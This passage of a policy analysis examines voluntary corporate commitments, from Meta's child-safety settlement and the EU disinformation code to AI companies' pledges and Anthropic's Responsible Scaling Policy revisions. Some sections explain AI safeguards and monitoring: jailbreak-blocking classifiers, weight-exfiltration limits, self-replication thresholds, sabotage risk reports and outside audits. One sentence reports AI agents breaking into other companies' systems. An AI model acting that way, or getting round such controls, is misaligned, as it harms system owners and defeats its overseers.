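The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt features similar to Meta's and also pay that amount between them. These conditions address free riding. If Instagram cuts teenagers off after an hour and TikTok doesn't, many will move to TikTok, which gains customers without becoming any safer. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the payment terms as cushioning Meta against that loss. But competitors have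 little reason to accept the conditions unless they fear losing similar lawsuits.

The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, only 2% of Meta's 2025 profit. The required changes may matter more, because several of them reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps, which Meta sells to advertisers. An independent auditor with wide access to information will assess the changes and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. PricewaterhouseCoopers' checks under the 2011 order relied on one federal agency to act on them, whereas this auditor can alert dozens of prosecutors, any of whom might have a political reason to respond. The states also won an injunction against further misleading statements about safety. These measures are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on teenagers.

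The settlement also ended the trial the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying, and before Zuckerberg had to testify. Companies that settle early keep their executives off the witness stand and their documents out of the news. The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement, by contrast, required them to keep their litigation documents open to the public.

### The $25 billion judgment

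New Mexico did not join the settlement and had a second case against Meta, over Facebook's privacy promises. On 25 September a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's 2019 penalty for the same scandal. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* quotes his ruling: "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false."

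The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The jury counted the audience for each misleading statement and found nearly 43.9 million violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. Mathew cut this by almost 90%. If he had counted only the 348,472 New Mexico users whose information Facebook said developers might have improperly shared, the maximum would have been about $1.7 billion.

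Meta's lawyers argued that the jury never found that any particular resident had seen the statements or been harmed by them. That is a serious objection to a penalty of this size, but a weaker one to the finding of deception, which concerns what the company said. Jurors also rejected the state's claim that Meta had lied about removing harmful content. Meta is appealing, and the payment is on hold.

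A much smaller California case over the same kind of promise ended in March, when a court ordered Meta to pay $50 million and follow detailed rules on sharing data with developers, according to PPC Land. Neither judgment came until almost eight years after Zuckerberg's apology to Congress.

### Europe's code on disinformation

In autumn 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation under pressure from the European Commission, which was threatening to regulate. The code included commitments to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts, stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread false stories, and help researchers. Each company chose which commitments to accept.

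Before anyone signed the code, a group of media, consumer and academic representatives advising the Commission objected that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and that it was "by no means self-regulation". The Commission largely agreed in its 2020 review. Companies had applied the code unevenly between countries, used different definitions, and given researchers too little data. They chose which figures to report, so a platform could announce that it had removed millions of fake accounts without saying how many remained.

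In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a stronger version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, country by country, in a common format. Signing was still voluntary, and in May 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, withdrew. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter still had obligations.

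A study published under the code that September found that disinformation was easier to find on X (formerly Twitter) than on the other platforms it compared. This is weak evidence that the code worked. Musk had dismissed much of Twitter's staff before leaving the code, so his ownership may explain X's result better than its departure does.

Breton's warning referred to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code as a code of conduct under that law, effective from July. Signing remains optional, but auditors must check every year whether a platform has kept the commitments it signed, and regulators can treat compliance as a sign that it is managing its risks properly. Regulators may also hold it against a platform if it refuses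 to take part without a good explanation.

Before the change took effect, several large platforms responded by dropping commitments they had made in 2022, including some on fact-checking. As with deception law, a company that expects its promises to be enforced has a reason to make fewer of them. But the Digital Services Act also covers platforms that promise nothing. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide a usable archive of its advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. X had left the code, which dealt with both issues, two and a half years earlier.

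## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models made three collective promises to governments: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None carries a penalty for companies that break it. The record of compliance is clearest for the Seoul promise, because it required each company to publish a particular document by a particular date.

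### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with President Joe Biden's administration in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House created no means of checking whether they did. President Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

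The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so on a literal reading, a company whose models trailed the leaders had promised nothing about them. The September version covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best model.

Academics were sceptical from the start. Brandie Nonnecke, who ran a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

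The main evidence on whether the companies kept their promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

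The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The table gives the average for each promise.

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts | 35% | 2 |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% | 2 |
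| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 17% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 92% | 14 |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their suitable uses | 64% | 1 |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% | 1 |
| Use AI on problems such as disease and climate change, and educate workers and citizens | 35% | 0 |

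A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In the paper's summary, eleven companies scored zero for protecting their weights, and the average score was 17%. The average is 23% in the detailed results because they give full marks to Palantir, a data analysis company that the summary counts among the eleven.

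### What the scores leave out

A low score may only mean that a company did not publish what it did. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures they looked for, so the others could probably have said more. Whether companies shared information with governments is harder to judge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models, but other companies may have shared information privately.

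Some scores are also too generous. Several companies that made no audio or image models received all four points for marking such content. This added 13 percentage points to their totals, as much as Apple's total score. All 16 companies earned a point for joining the same government consortium. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

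Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of them before the team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half the answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because promises such as "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" didn't say what would be enough.

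The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but sellers would do that without a pledge. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the promises. The same self-selection problem complicated the studies of Responsible Care, but researchers there had pollution records to help correct for it, and here they have none.

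Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to keep it and what they would have done without it. Anthropic had come closest, with a web page listing what it had done on each commitment. Other companies' accounts of their own actions were less reliable. Salesforce credited itself with inviting outsiders to report flaws, but did not say that its scheme for rewarding such reports covered its AI systems.

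### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

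The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before and during release, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They would explain how they planned to stay below those thresholds, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to assign responsibility for this work within the company and to be open with the public about it, except where openness would increase the risk. Each company chose its own thresholds but had to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

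At least ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by the end of that summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed, so those three were not a result of the pledge. Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft that it did not finalize until August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that missed the deadline.

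Six companies published their frameworks within days of the deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Soft drinks clustering just below the sugar tax threshold showed that the tax mattered for the same reason. Without the pledge, some of the six would probably have published eventually, but it is unlikely that all of them would have done so in the same fortnight. Frameworks published since then are weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because several American states have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans.

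The companies that made the Seoul commitments kept the promise that outsiders could check by looking for a document. Their promise to abandon a model that crossed their threshold is much harder to check and would cost the most to keep.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The order followed Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. It rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences for new models, Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety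 order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports.

The early-testing scheme is a programme that a government designs and companies may join, like the EPA's 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals. Early testing gives banks, hospitals and power companies time to repair weaknesses before criminals can use the same model to find them. That benefit doesn't depend on companies being honest about their own safety, so the scheme is less vulnerable than a pledge of good conduct.

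The testing framework's weakness is secrecy, as the government had not released its terms three months after Trump's order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them. A vice-president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext to block or weaken a model for political reasons. By contrast, the EPA published each factory's toxic releases, so researchers could compare participants with nonparticipants.

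### The White House Accord of September 2026

By September the pressure for binding rules had grown. That summer, AI agents (models that can act on computer systems by themselves) had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September, six weeks before congressional elections, three quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for regulation of all the leading American developers, including outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside each company.

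On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

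The one-page text describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
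- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord does not define "alignment" (roughly, a model behaving as its developers intend) or "robust internal controls", as one AI governance expert pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. It names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalty and gives the government no power to block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains.

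Under the text, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to work. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed. Certifiers of chemical companies had a similar job after 2005, with no discernible effect on emissions.

### The dates set in December

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model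 safety’*.

The promise about boards is weaker than the others. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These dates let outsiders check part of the Accord for the first time. In January anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditor is. It will be harder to find out what the auditor may see, because the companies have not promised to publish the auditor's contract or report. The minimum standards will be harder still to judge, because each company could meet that deadline by adopting standards it already follows.

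### The case for the Accord

Defenders of voluntary pledges can point first to their speed. The companies signed about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and had deadlines nine weeks later. American regulators estimated that a car safety standard often needs six to ten years to take full effect. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, so detailed rules could be out of date before they took effect.

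The companies also know their models better than any outsider does, and voluntary measures let them try different methods before a government picks one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and add that voluntary measures can work across countries with different legal systems.

The third argument is that the Accord prepares the way for law. The companies and Trump agreed in the text that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into laws or regulations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already includes many of the same principles. Similarly, in Europe, a voluntary code on disinformation became part of the framework of a binding law after seven years.

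But a voluntary code can also delay legislation. American cigarette companies cited their 1964 advertising code as an argument against further regulation for more than thirty years. Whether the Accord leads to legislation or delays it depends on what the companies do when Congress considers a bill. Several of them publicly supported binding rules in September. Lobbying for a law with outside enforcement would be the best evidence that they meant the Accord as a first step.

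### The case against it

Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who helped negotiate national security agreements with companies, criticized the Accord in detail in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. American law requires national security agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

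He slightly overstates this point. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signatories promise, though vaguely, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Martin's argument about money is stronger. He expects companies to move staff and computing power from building better models to making them safer only when the extra safety work is at least as profitable. He cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position needs new customers quickly, and the Accord does not make safety failures more expensive.

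Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the Accord will help the companies too much. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post in the newsletter AI Central, argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later copies the four layers into law, the six companies will have written rules they already meet, while smaller competitors pay to catch up. This would be a serious problem if the rules covered small developers, but lawmakers could exempt them. If the post is right about the signatories, the Accord has also changed little so far, and the December deadline for forming safety teams would be easy to meet.

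Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* His proposal would address the conflict of interest that weakened the audits of Bangladeshi factories and of Facebook's privacy programme. It would need a law, or at least a contract that gave the agency a right to the reports.

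A smaller problem is that Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same terms as companies that mainly build models. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for treating different kinds of company alike, and recommended separate promises for each role in the industry.

Competition law may limit what the companies can do together. They promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that federal officials would not object. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and that risk gives the companies a reason not to punish a member that breaks the rules, as it did for the chemical manufacturers.

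### Could consumer law reach a breach?

In principle the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat an AI company's broken promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's promises about privacy.

A lawsuit over the Accord itself would be difficult. The companies made a general promise to the president, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing an AI product. An opinion that companies "should" do something is hardly a false statement of fact. A company that missed the December deadline and said so would not have deceived anyone.

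The FTC would have a much better case if a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. Companies can advertise the four layers, and an advertisement can be false even when the promise behind it is unenforceable. The December dates also help, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a matter of fact.

The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. In its 2025 plan for AI, the administration told the agency to make sure its investigations did not "unduly burden AI innovation". Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursues companies for false claims about them. Even a successful first case would usually end in an order without a fine, as Facebook's did in 2011. State attorneys general can move faster where state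 law allows fines for a first violation, as New Mexico's did in the case against Meta.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. On 30 September, the day after the Accord was signed, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contained their agents and what they told the public, according to AI Central. Zweifel-Keegan, a privacy specialist, explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that a company is liable under consumer protection law for what its agents do. The investigation had begun weeks before the signing, so it did not depend on the Accord.

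## AI companies' own safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Anthropic published the first AI company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. By early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since required large developers to write and follow such frameworks. Anthropic's policy is the best test of whether a company keeps to its framework once doing so becomes expensive, because Anthropic has published every version and its reasons for the changes.

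### How an if-then promise works

The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add safeguards it chose in advance. If it can't add them, it must stop. The company sets these rules before it has a valuable model waiting for release and a strong reason to decide the danger is small.

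Anthropic (2023) based its version on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, covered the models available at the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could do half the tasks on a list related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, Anthropic had to have experts try to misuse the model and find no risk of catastrophe.

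Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these procedures. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved, but not because competitors' models were just as dangerous, since that would encourage a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund describe one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

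Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a group that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators tested practices to copy, and create agreement about the risks.

### Looser rules before the first test

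In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small breaches (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Others were not designed with the safety margin that the policy required to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

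Anthropic then relaxed the rules it had broken. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a written argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. Both are real problems, but it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a model passed a named test than to judge whether an argument is good enough.

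The same version widened the escape clause by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

In March 2025 Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft. Later that month it announced that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, and that stopping such insiders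 would have been unrealistic in the time available.

### The safeguards it did produce

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the added safeguards. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past the safeguards.

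Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, it required two people to approve access and began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this resistance to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The work needed many departments, each with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product, and other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked. Once the company had publicly declared the goal, one official could insist on it in every department.

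Karnofsky is an insider, and there is no similar company without a framework to compare Anthropic with. But he doubts whether the result was worth all the effort, which makes his account more credible. He is less positive about security, where he worries that concentrating on model weights led Anthropic to neglect routine protections. On balance, his account is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does when the goal is difficult but achievable.

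It is much harder to say how much danger the safeguards prevented. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and removed the general promise to stop. Anthropic mainly argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

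Another reason was that the tests had not given clear answers. Anthropic's announcement of the new version (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting together, but an ambiguous result was unlikely to do that.

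Some of the safeguards at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky adds that the commitment to pause had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to stop or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

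Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the risks were under control. On its policy page, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that level of ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its finding did not require one.

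One way to relieve this pressure is to remove the consequence. Another is to have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, much as inspectors from other utilities grade nuclear plants. Anthropic said in its new policy that no established organisations or procedures existed for such outside review, and promised to experiment with it.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most states, are now mainly recommendations for the industry.

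Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company went ahead with them. An outside reviewer must see the full report if it covers a model that could greatly speed up research and the public version leaves out important information.

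The table compares how four versions of the policy treat a model whose abilities have outrun the safeguards.

| Version | What Anthropic would do | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Could loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or release the model without adequate safeguards | Could lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
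| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Delay in the same two situations, and "strongly consider" pausing in others | Unchanged |

The two situations apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. Suppose four rivals with such models are close behind Anthropic, and three of them can make a strong case that their models are safe. Anthropic has no duty to match those three, because a single rival that can't make that case is enough to release it from the promise. The Bangladesh Accord dealt with a similar problem by making every member stop buying from a factory that refused repairs, but its members had all signed one contract, and Anthropic's competitors have agreed to nothing in return.

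Anthropic describes its difficulty as a collective action problem, like the one that leads companies to free-ride on an industry code. Karnofsky partly disagrees, because he thinks some companies close to the leaders don't want mutual restraint and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors will rarely take effect, and only a government could make those companies slow down.

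### GovAI's points for and against

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more favourable as they studied it. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work at great cost would show everyone that it took the danger seriously, while one that published a report calling the risk high and carried on would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies, many of which copied the original policy, will drop their own promises to pause without adding anything in their place.

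They think Anthropic could have done more by itself. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. It could have campaigned harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem. Under the new policy, the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

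In its favour, they argue that a company should be honest about what it will do, and they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained in such a structured way why it had gone ahead, and they note that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

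This defence is persuasive about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it is weaker as a defence of the frameworks themselves. If it is right, the most important promise in the best-known framework was never likely to bind the company that made it.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, welcomes Anthropic's honesty but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. His case rests partly on earlier statements by its employees. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, told him that staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In one public exchange, an Anthropic researcher rebuked someone who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause, and quoted the relevant sentence in bold.

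Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said Anthropic had benefited from its commitments because the company and its staff had used them to dismiss criticism, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. The tobacco companies' advertising code drew a complaint much like the last of these.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the change was not "any kind of U-turn" and that it would not have helped anyone if Anthropic alone had stopped. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had an escape clause, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firm promise. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that he and others had presented the early commitments as more rigid than they were, and that this showed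 poor judgement.

The documents support both sides. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and made the change before any model had required it to pause, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaching it. However, as late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The reason Anthropic gave for the change in 2026, that rivals would go ahead anyway, is also close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023.

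Karnofsky argues that binding promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do the wrong thing, and that people should judge a revision on its merits. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only way to enforce this promise. If a company can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes burdensome, without losing anyone's trust, the promise does little to constrain it.

### The new policy in use

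Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. All staff with regular clearance were previously entitled to read the full reports, but under the July 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, only 200 employees must receive them, and the others get a version with small omissions.

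Anthropic has met several of its roadmap goals. In April it reported that it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, an easy goal because it required only starting them. For a later, harder goal, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards and had compared it with the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and declared the goal met itself, almost three months early.

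Outside review has produced the most useful evidence so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report using a private version and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, but METR could say so if it did.

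PricewaterhouseCoopers never published this kind of disagreement about Facebook's privacy programme. The review also gives some support to Karnofsky's fear about pressure, because an outsider found it more plausible than the company did that a line had been crossed. Later in the autumn, Anthropic said in documents for its share sale that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply faster progress, and acknowledged that it had not always noticed such acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

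Anthropic did slow down in November, although no rule required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei announced the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. He said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. This counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never accept a costly delay once it had dropped the promise. But a delay is easier to accept when the company chooses it and sets its length than when it must last until the company's safeguards are good enough.

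### Disputes over OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks

A company can keep its framework and still decide what the words in it mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was cautious about the model's hacking skills and, for the first time, rated a model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It said OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken California's new law.

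OpenAI answered this point in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. Indirect tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but OpenAI had no definitive test for it. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

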